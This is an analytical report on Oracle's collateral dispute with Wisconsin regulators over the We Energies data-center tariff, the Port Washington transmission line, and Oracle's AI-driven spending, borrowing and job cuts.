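S&P's downgrade of Oracle to BBB- in July didn't change the size of the security, but it could raise what banks charge to provide it. Banks usually charge weaker borrowers more, and Oracle already has a credit line whose price depends on its rating. On a $7 billion letter of credit, each additional 0.25 percentage points costs $17.5 million a year. If the fee rose from 1.4 percent to 2 percent, Oracle would pay $140 million a year. At 3 percent, it would pay $210 million, only about 0.2 percent of its capital spending.

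The bigger danger is that some banks might refuse to take part or offer smaller amounts. If Oracle's rating fell to junk, banks could demand collateral from Oracle before issuing or renewing a letter of credit. In the worst case, they would want the full amount in cash, and Oracle would bear the cost of that deposit on top of the fee.

The downgrade may also have forced Oracle to post some security sooner. Kaeding reported that We Energies was working with Oracle to obtain a letter of credit or cash within 30 days of the downgrade, which would have meant by August 8. But at the end of July, a spokesperson for the utility's parent company had no timeline to give WisBusiness. Any security due by August 8 was probably much less than $7 billion, since We Energies had yet to build most of the plants.

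The downgrade also reduced what Oracle could gain from its lawsuit. Its new rating was below even the BBB minimum that We Energies had first proposed, so Lauber did not expect the outcome in court to change the collateral requirement in the near term. The original terms would matter again only if Oracle regained a BBB rating.

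## The attempt to loosen the rule, the lawsuit and its withdrawal

On June 10, 2026, twenty days after the commission issued its final decision, We Energies, Vantage and Cloverleaf petitioned it to reopen the tariff case. They filed Julia Robin's affidavit with the petition. Vantage and Cloverleaf had intervened in the case, but Oracle had taken no part in it and did not sign the petition. An opponent later used Oracle's absence against it in court.

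### Two requests in one petition

The petitioners wanted a looser rule for all investment-grade companies and, separately, a waiver for Oracle.

It is unclear how far the looser rule would have gone. In June, Wisconsin Watch called it a "stepped approach" that would ease the burden on companies with investment-grade ratings, which suggests that some might still have had to post part of the security. In July, Wisconsin Watch described it as an exemption for companies with investment-grade ratings, including BBB.

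The waiver concerned only Oracle. It would have let the company give We Energies a parent guarantee instead of cash or a letter of credit, as Clean Wisconsin explained in a June 17 response opposing both requests. Oracle also offered the $700 million letter of credit as a compromise.

The commission could have granted either request without the other. To loosen the rule for everyone, it would have had to conclude within weeks of its decision that the threshold was too strict. To grant the waiver, it would only have had to find that Oracle was safe enough. But the waiver would have been the kind of exception the commission had just tried to prevent by taking away We Energies' power to excuse customers from the requirements.

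### The legal test for reopening a case

Wisconsin law (Wis. Stat. 227.49(3)) allows the commission to reopen a case on any of these grounds:

- The commission made a material error of fact.
- The commission made a material error of law.
- Someone presents new evidence that is strong enough to reverse or modify the order and that nobody could have discovered earlier with due diligence.

Even then, the statute leaves the choice to the commission. If a party challenges a refusal in court, the commission's findings of fact must rest on substantial evidence, roughly enough for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion.

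Much of the petition fit this test poorly. A rule can be expensive without resting on an error, and Oracle could have described its finances to the commission at any time during the yearlong case. Before the commission chose a threshold, parties to the case had recommended the one that Indiana and Ohio use. That weakens, but does not defeat, an argument the companies could make, that nobody knew beforehand what an A- threshold would cost Oracle.

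### Did the commission give reasons?

The petitioners also argued that the commission had not provided "any reasoning for its modifications" to the security requirements. This argument came closer to alleging a legal error, but it was overstated. Clean Wisconsin pointed to two pages of the decision that give the commission's reasons, including its worry about risky customers.

Clean Wisconsin argued more broadly that the law required the commission to protect other customers. Wis. Stat. 196.192 allows the commission to approve a market-based rate only if it determines that the rate will not harm the utility's shareholders or customers who are not subject to the rate. If the original terms left either group exposed to harm, the commission had to tighten those terms or reject the tariff.

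Oracle later told the court that the A- threshold was not "needed to prevent harm" to either group. The statute does not settle that question. The commission exempts the strongest companies, so it evidently does not think the law requires it to eliminate all risk. The dispute was about how much risk is acceptable. The passages that Clean Wisconsin cited explain why the commission wanted a higher threshold than BBB, but they contain little about why it chose A- rather than BBB+. Oracle might have used that gap to challenge the threshold, but the substantial evidence standard favors the regulator on a question of degree like this one.

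### Oracle's size against its cash flow

The petitioners cited Oracle's equity value of almost $600 billion and its $40 billion in cash and cash equivalents as evidence that Oracle was safe. Ziehm quoted their claim that the cash "provides a significant buffer to protect creditors and counterparties" such as We Energies.

Clean Wisconsin replied that Oracle had not explained why its credit rating was so low if its business was so strong. It also cited the fall in Oracle's share price on June 11, the day after the petition. The filing dates the fall to June 10, but the news reports in its footnotes are from June 11 and 12. The $72 billion loss was at the day's low, when the shares were down about 12 percent. They closed down 8.53 percent, a loss of about $50 billion if Oracle was worth $592 billion beforehand, as WisPolitics reported.

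A one-day fall in a company's share price is weak evidence that it will default. Clean Wisconsin made a stronger point about cash. Oracle's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, was negative $23.7 billion in its last fiscal year. At that rate, $40 billion would last about 20 months without new borrowing or share sales. Oracle could raise more money, as it had all year, but the buffer would then depend on investors continuing to supply it. Oracle also had not set the cash aside for We Energies and could spend it on other data centers.

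### Would the rule drive investment away?

The petitioners warned that the requirements would "significantly narrow the pool of investors" for data centers in Wisconsin. Oracle predicted in its lawsuit that the requirements would force significant investment out of the state, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

Like Kihm, Tom Content of the Citizens Utility Board said that a company in trouble would struggle to borrow. In a statement published by WisPolitics, Power Wisconsin Forward objected that the changes would probably leave working families and small businesses with the financial risks of AI data centers.

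We Energies' parent, WEC Energy Group, soon undermined the investment argument. By late July, it was talking to three or four companies about data centers that would use up to 500 megawatts. Its chief executive, Lauber, said the financial requirements would not hurt WEC's chances with them, Kaeding reported.

WEC then raised its forecast for growth in electricity demand between 2026 and 2031 by 1 gigawatt, to 4.9 gigawatts, according to Edgeman's *What WEC Energy Group (WEC) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). Microsoft's region south of Milwaukee accounts for 600 megawatts of the added gigawatt, and a customer that Lauber did not describe in detail accounts for the other 400. WEC also raised its five-year investment plan by $10 billion, to $47.5 billion.

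Given these numbers, it is hard to argue that the rule has stifled investment in general. They are weaker evidence about companies with ratings like Oracle's, because Microsoft is exempt from posting security and the other customer may be too. Some companies with weaker credit could have gone elsewhere without telling anyone.

### Oracle goes to court

Oracle America Cloud Services sued the commission in Ozaukee County Circuit Court on June 19, nine days after the petition. Kiefer's *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules* (2026) described the lawsuit as a backup. Oracle said it would ask the court to pause the lawsuit if the commission agreed to reopen its own case.

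Oracle challenged only the security and credit requirements. It asked Judge Sandy Williams to set them aside and send the matter back to the commission with instructions to approve We Energies' original terms. Oracle claimed that the commission had exceeded its authority, acted without substantial evidence and failed to consider the "significant, adverse impacts" on Oracle and similar customers. It also called the cost of security "wholly disproportionate" to the risk.

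In its July answer, the commission called the complaint about evidence a "red herring", according to Ziehm's *Port data center operator drops PSC lawsuit*. It argued that the standards were needed to keep the rates "just and reasonable" and to protect other customers from harm or increased risk. The commission also accused Oracle of trying to overturn more than a century of case law and "dictate one-off preferential terms of service", Kiefer reported.

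Clean Wisconsin joined the defense on July 13. It argued in its court filing that Oracle had no standing to sue and had forfeited its claims by staying out of the commission's case "despite having ample opportunity" to participate. Oracle was planning to spend billions in reliance on the utility's proposal, and it could have foreseen that the commission might change the proposal, since that is why the commission reviews them. This would have weakened any reply that Oracle had no reason to object while the proposal suited it. Its absence especially weakened the claim about adverse impacts, since the commission could hardly weigh evidence that Oracle had not submitted.

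WEC filed to intervene in the suit but did not join Oracle as a plaintiff.

After S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- on July 9, the lawsuit offered the company less than the petition did:

| Request | What Oracle would have gained at BBB- |
|---|---|
| Petition: looser rule for investment-grade companies | Probably less security or none, if the rule covered every investment-grade rating |
| Petition: waiver for Oracle | A parent guarantee in place of cash or a letter of credit |
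| Lawsuit: We Energies' original terms | An exemption only if We Energies chose to grant one |

### The commission lets the petition lapse

The commission had 30 days to act on the petition, until Friday, July 10. It met on Thursday, July 9, but the petition was not on the agenda. State law requires at least 24 hours' notice of a meeting, and by Thursday evening the commission had not scheduled one for Friday.

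S&P downgraded Oracle on the day of that last meeting. The downgrade is unlikely to explain why the commission did not take up Oracle's request, because the commissioners had probably settled their agenda before they knew about it. They also left off Microsoft's request to clarify how the tariff would handle possible changes to federal rules on transmission costs.

Letting the deadline pass had the same practical effect as a refusal, but it meant the commission never ruled separately on the general change and the waiver or answered the petitioners' arguments one by one. We Energies said it was disappointed. In its statement to the *Financial Times* on July 20, the commission only confirmed the outcome.

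### Lauber's assurances in July

On a July 29 earnings call, Lauber expressed confidence that Oracle would provide the collateral and said that WEC was working with the company "to update their financial security" in line with the commission's requirements. The word "update" suggests that Oracle had already provided some security, although Lauber did not describe an earlier arrangement.

Asked about a further downgrade, Lauber said "we already have all the collateral we need", according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service (2026). Lauber probably meant that another cut would not increase the requirement, since Oracle already had to cover the full book value of its plants. The utility was still working with Oracle on the security at the time, so the remark probably did not mean that Oracle had already posted everything.

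Lauber also told investors that if Oracle abandoned the project in a "worst-case scenario", there would be "a lot of opportunities for that site". He had seen no sign that Oracle would leave. Another tenant would reduce the utility's loss, but finding one would depend on the data center market staying strong after one of its largest customers had pulled out.

### Oracle drops the case

Oracle filed a motion to dismiss its own lawsuit early on Monday, August 17. The motion gave no reason, and Oracle's attorney did not return a call from Ziehm. The commission said it was "pleased with this request" and stood behind its decision.

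Supporters of the rule treated the withdrawal as a victory. In Citizens Utility Board of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Wins as Data Center Safeguards Remain in Place* (2026), Content said the board had been confident the commission would win. The board also argued that Oracle's downgrade, soon after the company sued, had vindicated the regulators. Clean Wisconsin's spokesperson, Amy Barrilleaux, said other parts of the state could use the safeguards as a blueprint.

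The lawsuit was most likely withdrawn because it had become nearly useless to Oracle. Oracle was already arranging security with We Energies, and Lauber had told investors that the outcome in court would not change the requirement in the near term. The original terms would have let We Energies waive the requirement even at BBB-, so Lauber's remark suggests that the utility did not plan to. Oracle may also have preferred not to fight a regulator whose approval the project still needed for its power plants and transmission line. Both explanations are guesses.

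The withdrawal affects Oracle beyond the short term, because the company will still face the A- threshold if its rating recovers to BBB, unless the commission changes the tariff. The judge had not ruled on the merits, so the withdrawal left the legal questions open.

Those questions could return in cases about other Wisconsin utilities. In June, Northern States Power Company proposed a tariff that would require extra guarantees only from data center customers rated below BBB-, a threshold Oracle would still meet after the downgrade. Madison Gas and Electric proposed an A- threshold, but with lower collateral for companies rated BBB+ than for those rated BBB or below, which resembles the stepped approach in the June petition. Cloverleaf, one of the petitioners, signaled in August that it was considering data centers in Madison Gas and Electric's territory despite the proposed A- threshold.

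### Has Oracle posted the security?

On WEC's third-quarter earnings call in the fall, Lauber said Oracle had met its financial security obligations under the tariff. Edgeman did not report the amount or say whether Oracle had used cash, a letter of credit or both. As of early December 2026, neither detail appears to be public.

Lauber's statement does not mean that Oracle has posted $7 billion, since We Energies has yet to build most of the plants. The collateral is unlikely to be a parent guarantee alone, because the commission never granted the waiver that the petitioners had sought to allow one.

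The eventual amount is also uncertain. Oracle has agreed to subscribe to part of the electricity that We Energies buys from the Point Beach nuclear plant, which WEC expects to save customers about $300 million in fuel costs. Regulators must approve a 20-year extension of the purchase contract, which covers about 1,000 megawatts. The nuclear power would probably add nothing to Oracle's collateral, because the tariff bases security on plants that the utility owns, and We Energies would buy this electricity from NextEra.

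Growth at the campus could have the opposite effect. WEC forecasts 1.3 gigawatts of demand at the Vantage site through 2031 but sees potential for 3.5 gigawatts over time. Plants for the larger campus would cost about $19 billion at the $5.4 billion per gigawatt that Oracle's estimate implies.

### The transmission line starts over

The campus also needs a connection to the grid, and on August 6 the commission set that project back. American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns and operates transmission lines in the eastern half of Wisconsin, had applied in September 2025 to build the connection. It plans to build or rebuild 345-kilovolt lines and add up to five substations across parts of six counties. ATC originally hoped to break ground as early as May 2026 and serve the data center by December 2027, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board*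 (2026).

In December 2025, the commission deemed the application complete, meaning it had enough information for a review. ATC then redesigned proposed routes and added temporary bypass lines to prevent outages during construction. The commission's chair, Summer Strand, said ATC filed or refiled 564 documents in all, according to Schulz's *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan* (2026). She called the result a "moving-target application" that neither the staff nor the public could properly review.

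ATC considered the changes routine. Its lawyers pointed out that the commission had approved a solar farm in Barron County despite a late overhaul that moved an entire substation. They also argued that the commission had never before revoked a completeness determination. The three commissioners voted unanimously to revoke ATC's. They did not reject the project itself, but ATC had to file a new application, which it did in mid-September, as Kiefer reported in *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* (2026).

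The new application puts the power line's cost at $2.48 billion to $2.72 billion, according to Schulz's *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin's Costliest Ever* (2026), up from the $1.4 billion in Tomich's *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over* (2026). About $1.1 billion of the new estimate is for a system to stabilize the grid as Oracle's demand rises and falls. Without that system, the project would cost about $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion, which is within the $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion range ATC gave in July. Most of the increase seems to come from the stabilizing system rather than the new routes.

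### Can the campus still open in 2027?

Lauber told investors in the fall that the new filing should not delay Oracle's project. But Strand, the commission's chair, had acknowledged in August that the decision would affect construction timelines and when the line could enter service.

The timetable supports Strand. Lauber estimated that building the line would take about 12 to 15 months after approval. To finish by the end of 2027, ATC would need approval by December 2026, even if construction took only 12 months. Wisconsin Watch described the application process as taking six months, but the first application took about three months to be declared complete, and the commission then had another year to rule.

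| Scenario | Commission's ruling | Line finished |
|---|---|---|
| First application | By December 2026 | End of 2027 |
| New application, six months from filing to ruling | March 2027 | March to June 2028 |
| New application, on the first one's timetable | December 2027 | December 2028 to March 2029 |

The line will therefore probably be delayed by between three months and a little over a year. The "years of delay" that the data firm Aterio reportedly predicted would require a worse setback, such as a rejection or a long court fight.

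A late line would not necessarily leave the whole campus without power. The first building will need much less than 1.3 gigawatts, so Lauber could be right if it can open on existing lines. But WEC has not publicly explained how that would work, and ATC had told the commission that it needed the project to "reliably serve" the data center by December 2027. Faster construction might recover some time, but Content worried that it could mean paying workers double or triple overtime.

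An environmental lawsuit could also cause delays. Midwest Environmental Advocates sued the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources on behalf of Sierra Club Wisconsin because the department had approved permits for the campus without an environmental impact statement.

### Who pays for the line

According to ATC's application, Oracle will pay for the stabilizing system and other customers will pay nothing toward it. Content cautioned that this depends on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which sets transmission rates. The Wisconsin commission cannot order ATC to charge the data center's developers for the rest of the project. It can only set the minimum transmission charge in We Energies' tariff, which Commissioner Kristi Nieto called a "temporary stopgap measure".

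Oracle's collateral probably would not cover the transmission line either, because it is based on the plants We Energies builds for Oracle, and ATC would own the line. If Oracle left Port Washington early, We Energies could draw on billions of dollars for stranded power plants, but customers across the region might still have to pay for a line built largely for a data center that no longer needed it.

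## Oracle's spending, borrowing and job cuts

For most of its history Oracle sold database and business software, which costs a lot to write but very little to copy. It now also rents out computing power, a business it calls cloud infrastructure, which requires enormous amounts of building space, chips and electricity. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US securities regulators, puts cloud infrastructure revenue at $18.1 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31, up 77 percent from the year before. Capital spending rose 162 percent over the same period.

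### Paying first and earning later

At a site like Port Washington, a developer builds the data center and leases it to Oracle. Oracle fills it with servers and networking equipment, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the calculations for AI. A customer such as OpenAI pays to use the machines under a multi-year contract.

Oracle spends most of its money before any comes in. On May 31, it had $40.0 billion of construction in progress, up from $16.5 billion a year earlier. This was mainly servers, networking equipment and building work that it had not yet put into service.

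The example below uses invented numbers. Oracle spends $20 billion on equipment, then pays $1 billion a year in rent for 15 years and $1 billion a year for power and staff while the site is running. The customer pays $8 billion a year for five years.

| Year | Oracle pays | Customer pays | Oracle's total cash so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening | $20 billion | Nothing | −$20 billion |
| 1 | $2 billion | $8 billion | −$14 billion |
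| 2 | $2 billion | $8 billion | −$8 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $8 billion | −$2 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| 5 | $2 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 to 15, with no new customer | $10 billion in rent | Nothing | $0 |

Ignoring interest, Oracle recovers its money in the fourth year and has gained $10 billion by the end of the fifth. If it cannot find another customer, ten more years of rent use up the whole gain. A new customer would probably also want new chips, since Oracle expects its servers to last about six years.

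Oracle warns investors that its leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price, and that it might be unable to re-lease or reuse the space if a customer leaves. Similarly, under the Wisconsin tariff, Oracle may have to keep paying for a power plant long after OpenAI's contract ends.

### The OpenAI contract and the $638 billion backlog

OpenAI has described its agreement with Oracle as worth more than $300 billion over five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's total revenue of $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026.

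Oracle has received very little of that money. No customer provided 10 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2026, so Oracle earned less than $6.7 billion from OpenAI that year. OpenAI would have to pay about nine times that amount in an average year of the contract.

The rest of the contract is part of Oracle's remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Oracle (2026) reported $638 billion in these obligations at the end of fiscal 2026. If nearly all of OpenAI's $300 billion contract was still unearned, it made up about 47 percent of that total. This is an estimate because Oracle's note on contracted revenue does not break down the total by customer.

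| Date | Contracted revenue | What Oracle said had added to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2025 | $138 billion | |
| August 31, 2025 | $455 billion | Large contracts with three customers |
| November 30, 2025 | $523 billion | Meta, Nvidia and others |
| February 28, 2026 | $553 billion | Mostly AI contracts with chips that customers prepaid for or supplied |
| May 31, 2026 | $638 billion | Mostly more contracts of that kind |
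| August 31, 2026 | $664 billion | More than $30 billion of AI contracts |

The total jumped by $317 billion in the summer of 2025, when Oracle announced the contracts with three customers. OpenAI's contract probably explains most of the jump. Later growth came from a wider group of customers, including Meta and Nvidia, which Oracle named that December. By August 2026, OpenAI accounted for perhaps 45 percent of the total.

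Oracle also estimates when it will earn the $638 billion:

| Period | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to May 2027 | 12 percent | $77 billion |
| June 2027 to May 2029 | 34 percent | $217 billion |
| June 2029 to May 2031 | 34 percent | $217 billion |
| After May 2031 | 20 percent | $128 billion |

Oracle therefore expects to earn an average of $108 billion a year from existing contracts in fiscal 2028 and 2029, well above its total revenue in fiscal 2026. That depends on Oracle finishing the data centers on time and its customers being able to pay. OpenAI's contract does not guarantee that it will have the money, and Oracle acknowledges that some of its customers may be "highly leveraged" (deeply in debt).

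### The cash arithmetic for fiscal 2026

Oracle's operations generated $32.0 billion in cash in fiscal 2026, but the company spent $55.7 billion on equipment and construction, leaving free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion. The year before, free cash flow was just below zero.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $20.8 billion | $32.0 billion | $23.1 billion |
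| Capital spending | $21.2 billion | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$0.4 billion | −$23.7 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Debt at the end of the period | $92.6 billion | $129.5 billion | $125.3 billion |
| Cash and marketable securities at the end | $11.2 billion | $31.9 billion | $37.1 billion |

Despite its negative free cash flow, Oracle reported net income of $17.1 billion, including a one-time gain of $2.7 billion from selling its stake in the chip company Ampere. Accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it will be used, so most of what Oracle spent on equipment in fiscal 2026 will reduce its profit in later years.

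Oracle's capital spending was also $5.7 billion higher than the company had forecast. In March 2026, with less than three months of the fiscal year left, Oracle still expected to spend $50 billion.

Oracle raised about twice as much as it needed to cover the shortfall. It sold $43 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred stock that will later convert into common shares. It also paid $5.8 billion in dividends, which free cash flow does not include, and repaid $5.0 billion of maturing debt. It ended up with $20.7 billion more in cash and marketable securities than a year earlier, an increase equal to more than half of the $37 billion rise in its debt.

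In February, Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred stock. This is probably the $30 billion that Julia Robin said the company had raised in one day. If so, the money came from bond and stock investors rather than banks.

Oracle's long-term borrowing costs had already risen before the July downgrade, from 5.95 percent on 30-year bonds in September 2025 to 6.70 percent in February 2026. Some of that increase may reflect interest rates in general rather than doubts about Oracle.

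### What Oracle owes

Most of Oracle's $129.5 billion of debt at the end of May was in long-term bonds. Only $7.2 billion was due within a year, and $90 billion was due after May 2031. Oracle is therefore unlikely to face a sudden demand to repay most of what it owes. Interest on the debt came to $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026 and $1.4 billion in the following quarter.

Oracle's lease commitments are larger than its debt. At the end of May, it had committed to $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers. They did not appear on its balance sheet, because a company records a lease there only when it can start using the property. Most are due to begin by fiscal 2029 and run for 15 to 19 years. If $260 billion is the sum of the future rents, as seems likely, Oracle will owe about $14 billion to $17 billion a year once all the leases have begun, compared with the $2.8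 billion its operating leases cost in fiscal 2026.

Oracle expects to earn four-fifths of its contracted revenue by May 2031, but even a 15-year lease that began in the summer of 2026 would run until 2041. Most of the rent will therefore come due after the contracts that justified the leases have ended, so Oracle is relying on those customers to renew or on others to replace them.

Some leases have probably begun since May. The long-term part of Oracle's operating lease liabilities rose by $3.9 billion over the summer, to $30.6 billion.

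Oracle had also promised $13.3 billion under purchase agreements, mainly for data center power. In the same report, published in late June, the company warned that a downgrade could increase the collateral and letters of credit it had to provide. S&P downgraded Oracle less than three weeks later.

### Oracle's accounts and the Wisconsin tests

Oracle's balance sheet supports its claim that it could not meet the Wisconsin tariff's financial tests. For $7 billion of collateral, the tests require $14 billion of tangible net worth or more than $70 billion of liquidity.

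At the end of May, Oracle's assets exceeded its liabilities by $43.1 billion. But those assets included $3.2 billion of other intangible assets and $62.3 billion of goodwill, which is mostly what Oracle paid for other companies beyond the value of their identifiable assets. Without goodwill and other intangibles, Oracle's net worth was minus $22.4 billion. By the end of August, selling new shares had helped raise that figure to about $2 billion, which was still far too low.

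Oracle had about $42 billion of liquidity in May, counting cash, marketable securities and an unused $10 billion credit line. That was too little to pass the tariff's liquidity test for $7 billion of security. If the tariff counts the credit line, it was enough for security of less than about $4.2 billion. Oracle might therefore have passed the test while its power plants were still under construction, but its credit rating would have disqualified it anyway.

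Oracle's accounts show $31.9 billion in cash and marketable securities on May 31, less than the $40 billion in cash that the utility and the developers cited in their June 10 petition. The petitioners may have relied on an older balance sheet or on money that Oracle raised in early June. At the rate Oracle was spending, $31.9 billion would have lasted about 16 months, compared with 20 months for $40 billion.

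### Spending since June

Oracle (2026) reported capital spending of $28.5 billion for June through August, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Gupta (2026), in *Today is your last working day*, reported that Oracle planned to spend up to $95 billion in all of fiscal 2027. Oracle spent 30 percent of that maximum in the first quarter.

Free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, less negative than the quarterly average for fiscal 2026. That figure included $11.4 billion that customers had paid in advance, without which free cash flow would have been minus $16.8 billion. Oracle did not have to borrow this money, but it now owes those customers computing power. Over the four quarters to August, free cash flow was minus $28.7 billion even with the prepayments.

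For fiscal 2027, Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion by selling debt and shares. Oracle (2026) announced in September that it had sold $20 billion of common stock, half of the planned total. It has said it does not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, so any further borrowing this fiscal year would probably come between January and May 2027. Its debt fell over the summer because it used cash to repay $4.2 billion.

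Selling shares strengthens a company's credit because it raises money the company never has to repay. Existing shareholders bear the cost, since each of their shares then represents a smaller part of the company.

### A decline of 21,000 is not 21,000 layoffs

Oracle had about 162,000 employees at the end of May 2025 and 141,000 a year later, as Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI driven transition* (2026) reported. The net decline of 21,000, or 13 percent, is the number of people who left for any reason minus the number Oracle hired.

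Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* treats the fall in headcount as a count of layoffs, but the number of layoffs could be higher or lower. If Oracle hired 9,000 people during the year, for example, then 30,000 left, some of whom would have resigned or retired. Engadget also mentioned reports from March that between 10,000 and 30,000 employees had received an email telling them it was their last day, but that range is too wide to establish how many were laid off.

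Restructuring and related expenses rose from $374 million the year before to $1.84 billion, nearly all of it for severance. Oracle paid $1.34 billion in cash during the year and still owed $653 million at the end. If all 21,000 had been laid off, the restructuring expense would come to about $85,000 each.

Oracle cut more jobs in September 2026. Business Standard's *Oracle begins fresh layoffs as AI infrastructure spending keeps rising* (2026) reported the new round within days of the company's quarterly results. Hale's *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (2026) noted that Oracle was still hiring for AI and data center jobs.

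The best evidence about who lost their jobs is a review of dozens of LinkedIn posts in *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026). The posts were by people who identified themselves as former employees. They had worked in engineering, customer support and other roles, in divisions including Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and the health records business Cerner. People who post on LinkedIn may not be typical of everyone affected, but the posts suggest that Oracle cut jobs even in cloud infrastructure, its fastest-growing business.

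Oracle's restructuring budget gives a rough idea of how large the September round could be. In June, the company expected its current plan to cost up to $2.1 billion, of which it had already recorded $1.8 billion. It recorded up to $94 million more over the summer. That leaves a little over $200 million, enough to cut about 2,400 jobs at $85,000 each. Oracle could cut more jobs if it enlarged the plan, as it did in fiscal 2026.

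### What Oracle said about AI and its workforce

In its annual report, Oracle said that adopting AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". It also listed several other reasons for its job cuts, including changes in management, products and strategy, poor performance and acquisitions.

*Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (Stan, 2026) attributed the job cuts to AI. A Reuters story carried by Cyprus Mail more accurately described the restructuring as "partly driven" by AI. Oracle did not estimate how many jobs AI had replaced.

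Reporters have also suggested that Oracle cut jobs to pay for AI data centers. The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* described the cash from the cuts as redirected into the company's data center program. This is different from the claim that AI replaced the workers, because a company can lay off workers to pay for data centers without using AI to do their jobs.

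Oracle came closest to the second claim when it wrote that investments in other staff and regions, including work on its cloud infrastructure, had offset "certain of the cost savings". By this account, it put some of the savings back into its cloud business, but it did not say how much, or that it had cut jobs to pay for data centers.

### How much could the job cuts pay for?

Dividing each department's expenses in Oracle's annual report by its staff at the end of the year gives an estimated cost per employee of about $130,000 in services, $147,000 in administration, $239,000 in research and development and $328,000 in sales and marketing. The average across these four groups, which include 113,000 of Oracle's employees, is about $217,000.

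These figures are higher than pay alone because they also cover computers, contractors, advertising and other costs that remain when someone leaves. About two-thirds of Oracle's employees work outside the United States, often in countries with lower wages. A reasonable range is therefore $100,000 to $200,000 a year per job. The table includes $300,000 as an extreme case.

| Yearly cost per employee | Saving from 21,000 fewer employees | Share of fiscal 2026 capital spending | Share of the $95 billion planned for fiscal 2027 |
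|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2.1 billion | 3.8 percent | 2.2 percent |
| $200,000 | $4.2 billion | 7.5 percent | 4.4 percent |
| $300,000 | $6.3 billion | 11.3 percent | 6.6 percent |

At $200,000 per employee, a full year's savings would cover about 16 days of the capital spending planned for fiscal 2027.

Oracle's latest results suggest a figure near the bottom of the range. From June through August, it spent $389 million less on sales, research and services than in the same months of 2025. Over a year, that would come to about $1.6 billion. The comparison doesn't capture savings among the 26,000 employees who run Oracle's cloud and software business, because rising data center costs hide those savings. It also understates the effect of the cuts if Oracle raised the pay of those who stayed.

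The job cuts probably cost Oracle more than they saved in fiscal 2026. Oracle recorded $1.8 billion of restructuring expenses that year. Sales and marketing expenses fell by $320 million, mainly because of lower employee costs, and employee costs in services fell by $54 million, but employee costs in research and development rose by $234 million.

The claim that job cuts are funding AI is more plausible if the savings go toward interest instead of construction. The savings would cover only a small part of Oracle's construction spending, but they can recur every year, as interest does. At an interest rate of 6 percent, savings of $2.1 billion to $4.2 billion a year would cover the interest on $35 billion to $70 billion of debt. Nothing in Oracle's annual report shows that it planned the cuts for this purpose.

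The Wisconsin collateral had nothing to do with the decline of 21,000 employees, though The Jerusalem Post linked the two. The decline took place over the year to May 31, and the commission issued its final decision only on May 21. Oracle's expected bank fee of about $100 million a year also equals the cost of only 500 to 1,000 employees at the rates above.

### The case for Oracle's strategy

Oracle is building to meet contracts it has already signed, which are worth nearly ten times its fiscal 2026 revenue. In September 2025, it predicted that cloud infrastructure revenue would reach $18 billion in fiscal 2026 and eventually $144 billion a year. It met the fiscal 2026 target almost exactly.

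Growth has since accelerated, with cloud infrastructure revenue reaching $7.4 billion from June through August 2026, 121 percent more than a year earlier. Over the same months, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of new data center capacity, about two-thirds of what the Port Washington campus is expected to need. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* noted that revenue and adjusted earnings beat Wall Street's forecasts.

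Oracle says some customers have also prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts, which reduces how much the company has to raise. Its accounts show prepayments of $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026 and $11.4 billion in the following quarter. Chips that customers supply themselves can't be checked in the same way, because Oracle never receives or spends the money for them.

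A customer that brings its own chips also takes the risk that they will become outdated. These contracts reduce Oracle's exposure but don't eliminate it, because Oracle still has to pay rent on the building. The $75 billion is only about 12 percent of the $638 billion total, and most of it comes from contracts signed after OpenAI's.

So far, the new business is less profitable than the old one. From June through August, revenue from cloud and software was $4.3 billion higher than a year earlier, but the cost of providing those services rose by $2.8 billion, about two-thirds of the added revenue, not counting interest. Margins could improve as new data centers fill up, since Oracle pays for some space before customers can use it.

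Oracle told investors that it could delay some capital spending if money became tight. That would help if OpenAI or another large customer ran into trouble, because Oracle could stop buying chips for data centers it no longer needed, though it would have much less freedom to stop paying rent on the buildings.

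## Why Standard and Poor's cut the rating

S&P announced on July 9, 2026 that Oracle's "rapidly expanding AI infrastructure business is increasing its overall credit risk", as Milwaukee NNS quoted it. The agency lowered Oracle's long-term rating from BBB to BBB- and its short-term rating from A-2 to A-3. The short-term rating covers commercial paper, which companies sell to borrow for a few weeks or months. Many funds that buy commercial paper want a better rating than A-3, but losing those buyers is a small loss for Oracle because its debt is mostly long-term bonds.

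S&P gave both ratings a stable outlook, PPC Land reported, which means it did not expect to change them again soon.

### A bigger deficit than S&P expected

S&P had forecast that Oracle would spend $60 billion on equipment and construction in fiscal 2027 and run a free cash flow deficit of $24 billion. Oracle then announced that it would spend $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P raised its deficit forecast to nearly $42 billion.

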